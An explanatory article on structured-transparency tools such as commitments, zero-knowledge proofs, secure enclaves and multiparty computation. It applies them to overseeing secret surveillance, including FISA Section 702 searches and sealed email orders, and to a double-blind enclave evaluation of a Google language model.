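# Structured transparency: checking how powerful actors use AI without seeing their data

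## What an overseer would want to verify, and the tools for doing it

Structured transparency means arranging a flow of information so that a chosen party learns a chosen fact and nothing else. The practice is old. A secret ballot lets the public learn the vote count without learning how any individual voted, and a bomb-sniffing dog lets a guard learn that a suitcase is safe without opening it. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) gave both examples in a general account of the idea, using a name that Eric Drexler had proposed. Researchers have since applied the idea to artificial intelligence, where the fact to be checked may be how a government or company is using an AI system, and the records that would settle the matter are often secret.

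Much AI safety research aims to build systems that do what their operators ask. If it succeeds, such a system is only as safe as the requests of its principal, the person or body whose instructions it follows. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists surveillance, prediction, persuasion and automated decision support as ways AI may widen the influence of whoever controls it, even when it behaves as its operators intend. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) raises the extreme case of a small group using advanced AI to seize power without the many human helpers a coup used to need.

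An overseer is whoever has to check the principal: a court, a legislature, a regulator, an auditor, a treaty partner or the public. Principals often have good reasons to withhold their records from an overseer. A police force that published its searches would warn its suspects, and a company's instructions to an AI system can contain trade secrets or customers' medical details. Laws that demand transparency do not resolve this conflict by themselves. According to *Transparency as Answerability* (2026), even the most detailed regulatory frameworks leave unspecified what must be visible, to whom and under what conditions.

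### One promise, four claims

In a hypothetical case, an intelligence agency uses a language model to search a store of citizens' messages and has promised never to use it to search a citizen's data without a warrant. A company, the provider, runs the model on its servers and returns the answers, a process called inference. A parliamentary committee wants to know whether the agency keeps its promise. The agency refuses to share its search log because the log would show whom it is watching, and the committee accepts this reason.

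In that form nobody can check the promise. It has to come apart into narrower claims, and there are at least four.

An overseer would want to verify which model was running and with what system prompt, the standing instructions that the operator places ahead of every request. If the agency tells the committee that its model refuses any search without a warrant number, the committee needs to know that this model, with this system prompt, handled the searches on the days in question. Providers have begun to offer such evidence. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft Azure service that runs a language model in protected hardware, with a publicly verifiable policy naming the approved versions of the model, the supporting software and the system prompt.

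Another claim to verify is that each search had a warrant from a judge, in force on that date and covering the person whose messages the model searched. The committee may also want to know how many searches there were, because an agency that makes ten thousand a year is very different from one that makes ten, even if every search had a warrant. The remaining claim is that the log includes every search the agency made. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a paper on checking the work of AI data centres, treats this problem, record completeness, as separate from checking that declared work follows the rules.

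The US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) has already encountered that difference with an ordinary database, without AI. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act let US agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American communications companies. This collection includes messages from Americans who write to those foreigners, and FBI staff can search it for an American's name or phone number. The Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* explains that these searches have not required a warrant, although one federal district court held that the Constitution requires one. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that the authority lapsed on 12 June 2026, that collection continues under a one-year certification a court approved in March, and that Congress has not yet settled the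 warrant question.

A 2024 law required the Department of Justice (DOJ) to audit every FBI search of this collection that staff had labelled as concerning an American. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025) reports about 9,089 such searches in the year from April 2024, of which 127 broke the rules, a compliance rate of 98.6 percent. In August 2024, however, the department's lawyers learned of a filter in the FBI's main search system that let staff pick a name from a list of people in contact with a surveillance target and read that person's communications. The lawyers concluded that each use of the filter was legally a search. The system had never recorded these uses, so no one could count or check them afterwards. The lawyers thought most would have met the legal standard, since each one narrowed an earlier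 search, but they could not say that all would have. The FBI switched the filter off in early 2025 and later restored it with proper recording.

The government published totals of 5,518 searches for 2024 and 7,413 for 2025. Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics* argues that these totals include only known searches and that the real number is unknown. The article favours a warrant rule, but the Inspector General's account of the filter supports its factual claim. Even a flawless mathematical proof that 98.6 percent of the logged searches complied would give a committee no information about the filter.

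Searches can also be mislabelled. In their sample reviews, the lawyers found 66 searches about Americans that staff had marked as being about foreigners, or 0.6 percent of the searches they examined with that marking. An audit of every search labelled "American" would miss these. The published count also depends on what the FBI chooses to count. Just Security notes that the figure used to be the number of searches and now approximates the number of Americans searched for, which is lower.

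### The five components

Trask and colleagues describe two problems with the agency simply handing the committee the relevant lines of its log. The copy problem is that once the committee has the lines, no technical barrier stops it from passing them on. The bundling problem is that a fact is often convincing only alongside other facts. A customer who wants to prove to a barman that he is old enough to drink has to show his whole driving licence, including his address, because a date of birth cut out of the card would not be convincing. A warrant number on its own would be similarly unconvincing. The traditional remedy is a trusted intermediary, such as a judge or an inspector, who sees everything and reports only agreed findings. But the intermediary then knows more than anyone else in the arrangement and must also be overseen, which Trask and colleagues call the recursive oversight problem.

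Trask and colleagues use five components to describe a flow of information that avoids these problems. Input privacy is the ability to process information without seeing it. In the agency's case, a person or computer should be able to check the log without anyone on the committee reading the entries. Output privacy concerns what a reader can work out from the result. Suppose the committee receives monthly totals for each district, and a small district's total goes from zero to one in the week after a local politician's trip abroad. The committee can then make a good guess at who the subject was without seeing any log entry.

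The next two components give the committee reason to trust what it receives. Input verification assures it that the material came from the right sources, with log entries from the agency's real search system and warrants from real judges. Output verification assures it that the agreed calculation produced the answer. Both are needed because an agency could feed a genuine log into a program that skips every tenth line.

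Flow governance determines who can change the arrangement. If the agency alone can alter the checking program, it can undo the other guarantees. The committee could also abuse a power to add new questions on its own, by asking about one citizen at a time until it had rebuilt the log. Requiring the consent of both for any change, and perhaps of a court, would address these risks.

With paper records, more privacy usually means less verification, and vice versa. Trask and colleagues argue that newer tools loosen this trade-off so much that small actors can audit information they have no access to, and they present this as a solution to the recursive oversight problem. That is too hopeful for the agency's promise, because the tools replace trust in the inspector with trust in somebody else, such as a chip maker or the holder of a signing key, and do not by themselves produce a complete record.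 In one of the paper's examples, a verified election, the authority publishes evidence that lets each voter confirm that the tally includes their vote. Voters can notice if theirs is missing because they know they voted, but a citizen whose messages the agency searched in secret does not know there is an entry to look for.

The paper also acknowledges that it covers how to enforce an information flow and leaves others to decide what the flow should achieve. A perfectly enforced flow may still serve the wrong people, so the paper says one must always ask "ideal for whom?" An agency that designs its own scheme will probably choose to prove the claims it finds easy to prove.

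Bluemke, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*, applied the framework to AI. They added a further obstacle, the edit problem, which is that a recipient cannot tell whether information was altered before it was passed on. Their example is an AI model that someone changes after its audit. They discussed five uses, including outside scrutiny of unreleased models, proof that a deployed model is the one the auditors approved, and safety monitoring of private conversations such as those in a therapy app. They also described an early project intended to let outside researchers audit the recommendation systems of Twitter and Microsoft with PySyft, a software library that runs approved calculations on data the researchers never hold. They urged developers to build such tools on open, compatible standards so that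 users further down the line can check someone else's audit.

Most of these uses concern whether the model is biased or dangerous, or which version is running, while the agency's promise is about the person giving the model instructions. Bluemke and colleagues come closest to addressing the latter when they suggest that an AI firm could share governance of its model with an outside party, which would then know how and when the model is used.

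### The tools

OpenMined, a group that included several of the 2020 paper's authors, advises readers of its explainer *Structured Transparency* to start from the guarantees, because individual technologies keep changing. Six tools still recur, and all of them are useful in the agency's case.

The simplest tool is the commitment, a short published value that fixes a hidden record. It relies on a hash function, which turns any text into a short string of fixed length so that nobody can feasibly find two texts with the same string. Suppose the agency's log contains the entry "14 March, search 212, subject J. Novak, warrant 0193". The agency could publish the entry's hash, and if it later substituted another entry, the hashes would not match. But a journalist who suspects that Novak is under surveillance could write out a few million plausible entries, hash each one and look for the published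 string. To prevent this, the agency first draws a long random number r, called a nonce, and publishes C = H(r ‖ m), where m is the entry, H is the hash function and ‖ means joining the two end to end. If r has 256 random bits, the journalist cannot feasibly guess it. To open the commitment, the agency reveals r and m, and anyone can recompute C. This shows that the agency has not changed the entry since publishing C, but not that the entry was true.

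Publishing one commitment per search would be clumsy and would reveal the number of searches. A Merkle tree combines the commitments into a single value. With four entries, whose commitments are C1 to C4, the agency hashes C1 together with C2 to get A, hashes C3 together with C4 to get B, and hashes A together with B to get the root, which it publishes. Suppose a court later asks whether the log contains entry 3. The agency opens C3 and supplies C4 and A. The court computes B from C3 and C4, then the root from A and B, and compares the result with the published root. The court sees only entry 3 and two strings that reveal nothing about the other entries. In a log of about a million entries, it would need only 20 such strings. If the agency publishes a new root every day, with evidence that each day's tree extends the last, it creates a transparency log, an append-only record in which anyone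 can detect later tampering. The agency might still show one root to the court and another to the committee, so the two need to compare the roots they receive. They cannot tell from the roots whether the agency left a search out of the log.

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about hidden data is true and reveals nothing else about the data. A standard classroom version uses two balls, one red and one green, and a colour-blind friend to whom they look identical. You want to convince the friend that the colours differ. The friend holds the balls behind his back, swaps them or leaves them as they are, shows them again and asks whether he swapped. If the colours differ you answer correctly every time. If they are the same you can only guess, and the chance of guessing right 20 times running is about one in a million. All the friend learns is that the colours differ; he still cannot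 say which ball is red. The game has the three properties that define such a proof. Completeness means that an honest prover with a true statement succeeds, soundness means that a cheat with a false one almost always fails, and zero knowledge means that the verifier learns nothing beyond the truth of the statement. (Completeness in this sense has no connection with record completeness.)

Modern proofs replace the back-and-forth with a single file that anyone can check. The agency could prove that every entry under a published Merkle root carries a judge's valid signature on a warrant for the right person and date, without showing the committee any names or warrants. However, the condition being proved must be exact. Rowstron (2026), in *Agentic Witnessing*, notes that these proofs work well for precise algebraic conditions but poorly for qualitative ones.

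Zero-knowledge methods face a stricter limit when a claim depends on an outside judgement, such as a physician's opinion or a laboratory test. In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) model the source of that judgement as an "oracle" that both prover and verifier can consult. They prove that no zero-knowledge method works for every claim of this kind, even if the verifier can take any reasonable amount of time. Their proof uses a huge table of random bits in which the prover claims to know a row of zeros. A cheating prover can pick any row, pretend that it is all zeros and send exactly the messages an honest prover would send. The verifier can expose the cheat only by looking up that row, but if it does so every time, it also learns the honest prover's secret row. A drug company has the same problem when a partner wants to test its secret molecule, because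 the partner needs the molecule to run the test.

The solution is for the outside source to sign its answers. Chiesa and colleagues showed that if each answer carries a digital signature, which anyone can check but only the key holder can produce, every such claim can have a zero-knowledge proof, under one standard assumption about hash functions. This suits the agency because a warrant is already a signed judgement. The committee can check a proof that some judge signed the warrant for the Novak search, without learning about Novak or asking a judge whether the search was justified. It must then trust the court to see the request, sign only what is genuine and keep the signing key safe.

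A secure enclave provides the same kind of assurance in a different way. It is a hardware-protected area of a computer whose contents the machine's operator, by design, cannot read or alter. The agency's log goes in, an agreed program counts the searches that lack a warrant, and only the count comes out. To let an outsider check which program is in the enclave, the chip hashes the software and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. This signed report is called a remote attestation. The committee checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the program it approved. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) expresses the resulting guarantee as Output = Program(Input). Enclaves can handle large programs, including whole language models, but relying on them requires trusting the chip maker and the physical security of the machine. Microsoft already sells inference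 in enclaves, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) judges that enclaves on AI chips still need research and development before a regulator could rely on them to check a developer's workload.

Multiparty computation lets several parties compute a joint result while each keeps its own input hidden. Say the agency has three field offices that made 12, 7 and 30 searches, and they are willing to reveal only the combined total. Each office splits its number into three random-looking shares that add up to it when the thousands are ignored. The first office might split 12 into 481, 902 and 629, which add up to 2,012 and so count as 12. Each office keeps one of its shares and sends one to each of the other two.

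| | Share held by North | Share held by South | Share held by West | True count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North's count | 481 | 902 | 629 | 12 |
| South's count | 350 | 218 | 439 | 7 |
| West's count | 77 | 640 | 313 | 30 |
| Column total, ignoring thousands | 908 | 760 | 381 | 49 |

Each office adds up the shares it holds and announces the column total. The three totals sum to 2,049, which counts as 49, and no office has seen another's figure. More elaborate versions can compute almost anything. Trask and colleagues note that they need less calculation than homomorphic encryption, which computes directly on encrypted data, but that the parties must exchange far more messages. The same method can serve flow governance, since a calculation that needs shares from the agency, the court and the committee cannot run unless all three take part. The method does not stop an office from entering a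 false number.

Differential privacy protects the published result. The agency adds random noise to each statistic, just enough that the presence or absence of any single record makes little difference to what a reader sees. Formally, for any two logs D and D′ that differ by one entry, and any set S of possible published figures, the method M must satisfy

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S],

where a smaller ε means stronger privacy. With ε = 0.5, one extra search can make any published figure at most 1.65 times as likely. For a simple count, the standard recipe then adds noise with a typical size of about 2. On a national total of 7,413 nobody would notice. On the small district's total of one, the noise drowns the signal, as it should. If one person can account for ten entries, hiding that person takes ten times the noise.

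Differential privacy suits reporting the total number of searches, but not checking the agency's promise that it makes none without a warrant. A noisy count cannot distinguish zero from one, so that check needs an exact method. An agency that generates its own noise could also redraw it until it liked the result, so the committee would want proof that the draw was honest.

### Comparing one scheme with another

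Anyone evaluating a scheme built from these tools can first ask which claim it verifies. A proof that the right model was running and a proof that every logged search had a warrant can each be mistaken for proof that the agency behaved properly, but neither implies the other. The second question is whom the overseer must still trust. Every tool requires trust in someone, such as the judge who signs the warrants, the manufacturer whose key is in the chip, or the engineers who wrote the checking program. A scheme improves on a human inspector only if the committee has better reason to trust these people than to trust the inspector.

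An overseer needs to check separately whether the records are complete, because a scheme can be sound in every other respect and still miss searches that were never logged, as with the FBI's filter. It helps to find out where a search becomes a log entry and who controls that step. If the agency does, it can leave searches out before the cryptography protects the log.

Schemes also differ in maturity. Some are theorems, some are prototypes that a research team ran once, and some are products with paying customers. The same tool can be at different stages for different jobs. Finally, schemes differ in who has accepted them. Congress could impose record-keeping on the FBI by statute, and a regulator can make a company's licence depend on an audit. Nobody has that power over two rival states, so a scheme between them needs the consent of the state it is meant to check.

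## Secret surveillance orders: a cryptographic scheme for holding courts and police to account

American police can obtain a suspect's emails from a technology company under the Electronic Communications Privacy Act (ECPA). They ask a federal judge for an order and, if the judge signs it, take it to the company, which either hands over the data or challenges the order. The account's owner often doesn't find out, because the judge can seal the order, which hides it from the public for a time, and ban the company from telling its customer. This secrecy is justified because suspects who knew about the order could change their behaviour and ruin the investigation.

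In 2016 Google received 27,850 requests from US law enforcement about 57,392 accounts, and Microsoft received 9,907 about 24,288 accounts. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) takes these numbers from the companies' voluntary reports and notes that the public has little other information. The work, done at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), began with the complaints of Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge who handled such requests. Smith observed that courts forget many of the orders they seal, so temporary seals become permanent. Someone who wants to know whether the police read their email would have to find out that a sealed record exists in some courthouse, confirm that the seal has expired and ask for the document. Appeals are rare because targets cannot appeal an order they do not know about, companies save money by complying,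 and an agency that loses before one judge often prefers not to risk a precedent that would bind it everywhere.

Smith proposed that every sealed order have a public cover sheet listing the kind of data, the suspected crime, how long the order would stay sealed and why. On a cover sheet, a court can only state a fact or leave it out. Frankle and colleagues wanted courts to also be able to publish evidence about documents that stay hidden, such as evidence that two of them agree.

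### What each party posts

The scheme centres on a public, append-only ledger. The Supreme Court, the appeals courts or the courts' administrative office could maintain it. Judges, agencies and companies sign their entries with digital keys. Suppose an agency wants the contents of one email account.

If the judge approves, she posts a commitment to the order and, at a minimum, the date the seal expires. She can add as much of Smith's cover sheet as she thinks safe. After the expiry date, anyone can ask her to open the commitment, and she either opens it or refuses in public.

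The agency next commits to its request for data and posts a zero-knowledge proof that the request agrees with a judge's order. It sends the company the request, the signed order and the random number it used to make the commitment. The company checks the judge's signature, recomputes the agency's commitment and looks for it on the ledger. If these checks pass, the company hands over the data and posts a commitment to it, with a proof that the order covered the data. The public can check all the proofs and ask the agency to prove something further about a particular request. If the agency declines, a judge decides whether it must comply and announces the decision.

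These steps would make it harder to forge judges' signatures on surveillance orders, which a Brooklyn prosecutor arrested in 2016 was accused of doing for about a year to eavesdrop on a love interest. A forger would not have a judge's key, and the false order would not match any judge's commitment on the ledger.

The team built three kinds of proof. The first shows that whoever posted a commitment can open it, which rules out posting gibberish. The second shows that two commitments have the same content, for example that the email address in the agency's request is the one in the judge's order. The agency needs the judge's random number to make this proof, so the judge includes it in the sealed paperwork. But the proof also reveals which order the agency relied on, and so perhaps which judge signed it and when. The third avoids this by showing that the request matches some order on a list,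 without revealing which one.

The team's proofs can link a request to an order only by showing that the two have identical content. The design also calls for a proof that the company supplied only the data the order allowed, but the team did not build it. Checking whether two email addresses match is easy, but an order for "messages concerning the shipment" would be much harder to turn into an exact condition.

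### Counting orders without pooling them

The public cannot learn from the commitments how much surveillance of each kind takes place. Each judge knows her own figures, but her court may not want to share them with other courts' staff. In principle, multiparty computation could total the figures without revealing any individual judge's. But with about 900 federal judges, a calculation in which every judge exchanges messages with every other would be slow, and it would stop whenever one judge went offline.

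Frankle and colleagues therefore copied the hierarchy of the courts. Each judge splits her figure into twelve random-looking shares, as the field offices did in the earlier example, and sends one to each of twelve federal appeals courts. The appeals courts' servers then compute the result together. Even if eleven of these courts pooled their shares, they would learn nothing about any judge's figure, so one honest court is enough to protect it.

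The servers can compute totals, such as the number of orders in drug cases, and thresholds, such as the number of courts that issued more than ten orders for Google's data. A threshold can show whether a few courts account for most of the surveillance, which the companies' reports do not show. The results are exact, so a small district's figure could still reveal an investigation. The paper suggests grouping orders by crime or by company instead of by district, and not publishing too often.

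### What the prototype cost to run

The team simulated the courts on one computer with 16 processor cores, using random data of realistic size. When all the judges took part equally, adding up figures from 300 of them took nearly eight minutes. When the twelve appeals courts did the work, adding up figures from 1,000 judges took less than 20 seconds. Threshold calculations were much slower, taking tens of minutes for large groups. These timings exclude network delays, and the 20-second figure also excludes the time before the shares arrived. Neither omission matters much for a report that comes out once or twice a year.

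Each zero-knowledge proof was only 287 bytes long and took between a few seconds and a couple of minutes to make. To check a proof, a reader also needs a verification key, a file that is the same for all proofs of one kind.

| Statement proved | Size of verification key | Time to check one proof |
|---|---|---|
| The poster can open the commitment | 10.6 kilobytes | a few milliseconds |
| The request matches one named order | 20.8 kilobytes | a few milliseconds |
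| The request matches one of 100 orders | 1.0 megabyte | 40 milliseconds |
| The request matches one of 1,000 orders | 10.2 megabytes | 338 milliseconds |

Whoever generates the keys must also be trusted to destroy the secret random numbers used to make them, because anyone who kept a copy could "prove" false statements. Frankle and colleagues propose that the Supreme Court, the courts' administrative office and bodies from other branches of government generate the keys jointly. The proofs are then sound as long as at least one of these institutions is honest.

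### Proving procedure and proving legitimacy

A year earlier, *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey et al., 2017) had proposed commitments and zero-knowledge proofs for decisions that governments and companies make by computer. These were meant to establish what the paper calls procedural regularity, meaning that the decision-maker applied one rule to everyone and fixed it before knowing whom it would affect. The decision-maker publishes separate commitments to the rule, a person's data and the result, then proves that applying the committed rule to the committed data gives the committed result. If the commitment to the rule is the same in every case, the rule was too. A court can later order the decision-maker to open all three commitments.

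The main example is the US diversity visa lottery, which offers 50,000 permanent visas a year to people from countries that send few immigrants. Some applicants suspect that the US government chooses its friends as winners, and winners may face reprisals from people who share the suspicion. The first results announced for the 2012 lottery were wrong because of programming errors and lax management. Publishing the program would not have been enough to let people check the results, because it took its random numbers from the computer's operating system and nobody could rerun the draw. A full check would also have exposed the applicants' personal data.

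In the redesign, the State Department commits to its program well before the draw and commits to all the applications. The random order of applicants comes from a starting number that the department cannot choose alone, such as one drawn at a public ceremony. The department then proves that the committed program, run on the committed applications, produces the announced winners.

That proof would show that the department followed one procedure, but not that the applications were real or that the rule was a good one. Kroll and colleagues concede in a footnote that the department could add invented applicants and give a winning place to anyone it liked, and that preventing this is technically difficult. A program can also match its specification when the specification itself is unlawful. Kim (2017) argued in a reply, *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, that the causes of bias often lie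 in wider social processes and not in the code, so technical tools alone cannot prevent discriminatory outcomes. Kroll and colleagues do not really disagree, since they want courts and other reviewers to keep judging fairness after the fact, using the reliable evidence their tools would provide of what the rule was.

The same limit applies to surveillance orders, because the proofs do not show whether the evidence justified an order. If a judge signed every request without reading it, every request would still match an order and every proof would verify. The scheme could help with this indirectly, because people can read and criticise an order once its seal expires, and the joint statistics could include the number of judges who never refused a request.

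*Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* (Goldwasser and Park, 2017) addresses a harder case, in which the rules themselves are secret. Shafi Goldwasser, who helped invent zero-knowledge proofs in the 1980s, and Sunoo Park also worked on the surveillance scheme. Their earlier protocol lets the public check that secret records obey secret rules, and it prevents officials from back-dating a record. This is somewhat useful to a court or committee allowed to read the rules, which could test them against a firm record. It gives everyone else little assurance, because a secret rule that permitted everything would always pass the audit.

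### If an official never posts an entry

Frankle and colleagues say that technology alone cannot force a ledger to match what happened, but for most of the paper they assume that the ledger is accurate. They expect missing entries to be caught because somebody else usually sees the event. If an agency sends a company a request without posting a commitment, the company can refuse and tell the judge. If the company fails to post, the agency can report it. They trust judges to post reliably, but a judge who forgot would probably be told, because without her commitment the agency has nothing to match its request to.

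The defence fails when the agency and the company collude. They can post nothing, or post a consistent false story, and no outsider could tell. The paper's remaining safeguard is the criminal trial, where a judge should ask whether the ledger contains the proper entries for the evidence. But many investigations never reach trial because no charges follow, as MIT News' *Holding law-enforcement accountable for electronic surveillance* notes. Frankle and colleagues also suggest using their scheme for national security surveillance under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. They acknowledge that much of the data collected there may never leave the intelligence agencies, so trials would provide almost no safeguard in that setting.

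An official might also post a commitment and later refuse to open it, or destroy the random number needed to open it. Kroll and colleagues suggest that courts treat this like the destruction of evidence and assume the worst about the contents. If the official never posts an entry, a court has no commitment on which to base that assumption.

Posting therefore needs a legal duty backed by a penalty, which the scheme leaves to lawmakers. American experience with similar duties is discouraging. *An Empirical Analysis on the Use and Reporting of National Security Letters* (2024) cites a 2021 headline from The Markup, a news site, reporting that thousands of geofence warrants, which seek data on every phone in an area, appeared to be missing from a California transparency database. The FBI's unrecorded filter searches continued after the 2024 law required agents to record their reasons and obtain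 approval. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal institute that campaigns for tighter surveillance rules, adds that in March 2026 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court reportedly found the FBI using a similar tool without tracking the searches.

A statute set a deadline for declassifying that court's opinion. Almost two weeks after the deadline, the government had still not released it, according to *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* (Baratta, 2026). At the end of October, Laperruque (2026), in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, accused the administration of breaking the law to hide its misconduct. Journalists had noticed the missed deadline, but nobody was both able and willing to compel the release. A ledger entry with an expiry date would have made the missed deadline obvious, but it would not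 have forced the government to publish.

No court seems to have adopted the scheme. In August 2018, MIT News reported that the team was exploring a prototype for real use with individual federal judges and quoted Smith's hope that court administrators would embrace it, but no announcement of a working system appears to have followed. Lawmakers have meanwhile pursued ordinary legal remedies. Law360's *House Passes Bill To Curb Secret Prosecutor Orders* reported that the House of Representatives passed a bipartisan bill in 2026 to make prosecutors' use of gag orders on telephone companies more transparent.

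The courts' caution is understandable, even though the scheme takes little computation. In a district with little crime, a single new commitment from a known judge might alert a gang that it is being watched. The paper offers several ways to reveal less, such as letting a judge sign as an unnamed member of her circuit or having the appeals court post for her, but each also gives the public less to check.

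### Applying the scheme to the agency's searches

The intelligence agency that promised never to search a citizen's messages without a warrant could use most of this design. A judge who signs warrant 0193 for J. Novak posts a commitment to it. When the agency runs search 212, it posts a commitment to the log entry and a proof that the subject matches the subject of one of the last 1,000 warrants. At a couple of minutes per proof, 10,000 searches a year would take one computer about two weeks. The proof should also show that the warrant was in force on the day of the search. This would require "less-than" comparisons to check dates, which Frankle and colleagues mention as a possible extension but had not built.

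The parliamentary committee would then have good evidence that every logged search had a warrant, and it could count the logged searches by counting commitments. It could not get that number from the courts' joint statistics, because one warrant might lead to a single search or to thousands. The scheme would not show which model or system prompt the agency used.

Whether the log is complete depends on who else sees the searches. In the email case, the company holds the data, answers to its customers and can refuse a request. Here the agency already holds the messages, so the only outsider that could see the searches is the provider running the model. The provider could refuse any search that has no matching ledger entry, and post a commitment of its own. This check would help, but the provider works for the agency and may not want to lose the contract. If the agency moves the model to its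 own computers, no outsider sees the searches. The FBI's filter was a case of this kind, since staff were searching a collection the bureau could already access.

Language models add a problem that did not arise in the 2018 design. An order for an email account names the account, but a request to a model need not name anyone. An analyst could ask for "everyone who complained about the minister last week", and the model would search the messages of people no warrant covers. Or the log entry could give Novak's name and a valid warrant while the analyst's question was about his sister. The proof would not detect this, because it only compares two fields that officials filled in. A provider could commit to the full text of every question and answer, so that a court could open a suspicious one later, but someone would still have to read it to decide whether it stayed within the warrant.

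Unlogged searches may be easier to prevent than to detect. *Automatic verification of transparency protocols (extended version)* (2023) describes transparent decryption, which other researchers have proposed for search warrants. The data stay encrypted, and several trustees each hold part of the key, which they use only after checking that the required evidence is in a log. If the court and the committee each held a part, the agency's model could not read Novak's messages until the log contained an entry for the search. The trustees would have to be available day and night and not collude with the agency. The agency would also have to receive the messages already encrypted, because it could search any readable copy it kept without the trustees knowing.

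## Testing a secret model with secret questions: Google DeepMind's double-blind evaluation

Secure enclaves have come closer to real use than the surveillance ledger has. In August 2026 Google announced that outsiders had tested one of its commercial language models inside an enclave to verify how it responds to dangerous requests. The design hid the test questions from Google and the model from the testers.

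The developer wants to protect the model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training, and the program that runs them, because anyone who copies both has the model. The tester wants to keep the questions secret because a later model trained on them may score well by remembering the answers. Testers usually send their questions in readable form to the developer's servers. The developer can promise not to keep them, but a copy may still end up in its training data by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), the technical report on the pilot, cites evidence of such leaks in roughly half of 31 models that other researchers examined. The developer could instead give the tester the weights, but the team knew of no outside tester that had received a leading model's weights in order to protect a test.

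Five organisations took part in the pilot. Google supplied the model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and the computer. OpenMined supplied its PySyft software. MLCommons, which runs a safety benchmark called AILuminate, supplied questions from a reserve that no model had processed. The questions covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) ran the test and graded the answers. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own questions about content harmful in Singapore.

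AVERI gave Google a confidential report and nobody published a score, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The public therefore learned about the method but not about the model's safety. The participants call the model "frontier-class", a generous label for the one Google described as the cheapest and fastest of its 2.5 family. Google made it generally available in July 2025, but its weights were still a trade secret, whereas earlier enclave trials had used only public material.

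### The audits that came before

The first PySyft audits of this kind were of social media. After a terrorist killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019, governments and technology companies formed the Christchurch Call to act against extremist content online. In 2022 the group started a project to let outside researchers study the algorithms that recommend posts and videos. By November 2023 OpenMined had installed PySyft at LinkedIn and Dailymotion, a French video site, and four outside researchers had used it, according to *Privacy-preserving third-party audits on Unreleased Digital Assets with PySyft*, a page on the UK government's website.

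*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes the Dailymotion audit. The company loaded a server with data showing how strongly its algorithm recommended each video. It gave the researchers invented data with the same structure, so they could write and test a program without seeing the real records. They submitted the program with an explanation of their question, and Dailymotion reviewed it and let it run on the real data. The researchers received only the answer, which was that the algorithm did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos. OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing* reports that they also found that a tenth of Dailymotion's videos received 75 percent of its recommendations, while LinkedIn spread its recommendations more evenly.

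LinkedIn's data had about 70 million rows, each recording the top post in a user's feed during one session. OpenDP, a project that develops differential privacy software, reports that LinkedIn required noise in every answer and set a "privacy budget". Each answer uses up some of the budget because the values of ε add together. Two answers with ε = 0.5 each have a combined ε of 1, so a single record can make that pair of answers at most 2.7 times as likely. Once the researchers have used up the budget, they can't ask any more questions. This limit protects users but also lets the company decide how much outsiders can find out.

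The companies also chose which data to load, read the researchers' programs and could refuse any question. Beers and Toner argue that companies can no longer use privacy and trade secrets as conclusive excuses for keeping researchers out, and that legislation should make them answer important questions they would rather decline. Both companies had volunteered, so the audits support the first point only for companies that want to cooperate.

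In these audits only one side had secrets, but in 2024 OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute rehearsed a test in which both sides would. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for one of Anthropic's models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions, stood in for the institute's secret test. GPT-2 processed the questions in an enclave on Microsoft's cloud, running on an NVIDIA H100, the first graphics chip with enclave features.

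The exercise took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Transferring the files, running the computation and delivering the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. People spent most of the time agreeing on what to run. The team also had to show the researcher the model's full internal design, which did not matter for GPT-2 but would have been unacceptable for a commercial model.

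### From the chip to the data

Trask and colleagues trace the chain of trust behind a remote attestation from the chip factory to the moment a cloud customer sends its data to the enclave.

1. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip derives a private signing key from them, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so that anyone can tell whether a signature came from a genuine chip.

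2. When an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. It destroys the key when the enclave stops. Someone who took the memory out of the machine would find only scrambled data.

3. Each layer of software measures the next before handing over control, which means that it computes a hash of the next layer's code. The firmware measures the operating system, for example, before the operating system can do anything.

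4. The developers publish the source code and arrange for reproducible builds. Anyone who compiles the code gets exactly the same file, bit for bit, and so the same hash. Without this step the hashes would show that the software was fixed, but not which software it was.

5. Each party sends the enclave a fresh nonce, and the chip signs a report containing the nonce, the hashes and a new public key that the enclave created when it started.

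6. Each party checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates, looks for its own nonce and compares the hashes with those it expects. It can compute the expected hashes itself or ask someone it trusts to do so.

7. If everything matches, the party sends its data through a channel that only the holder of the enclave's new private key can read. If anything differs, it sends nothing.

Enclave hardware commonly combines the measurements into one running value. If the current value is M and the next layer has the hash h, the chip replaces M with H(M ‖ h). Software can extend this value but cannot set it to a number of its choice. A tampered operating system therefore cannot conceal the tampering, because the firmware adds the system's hash before the system starts running.

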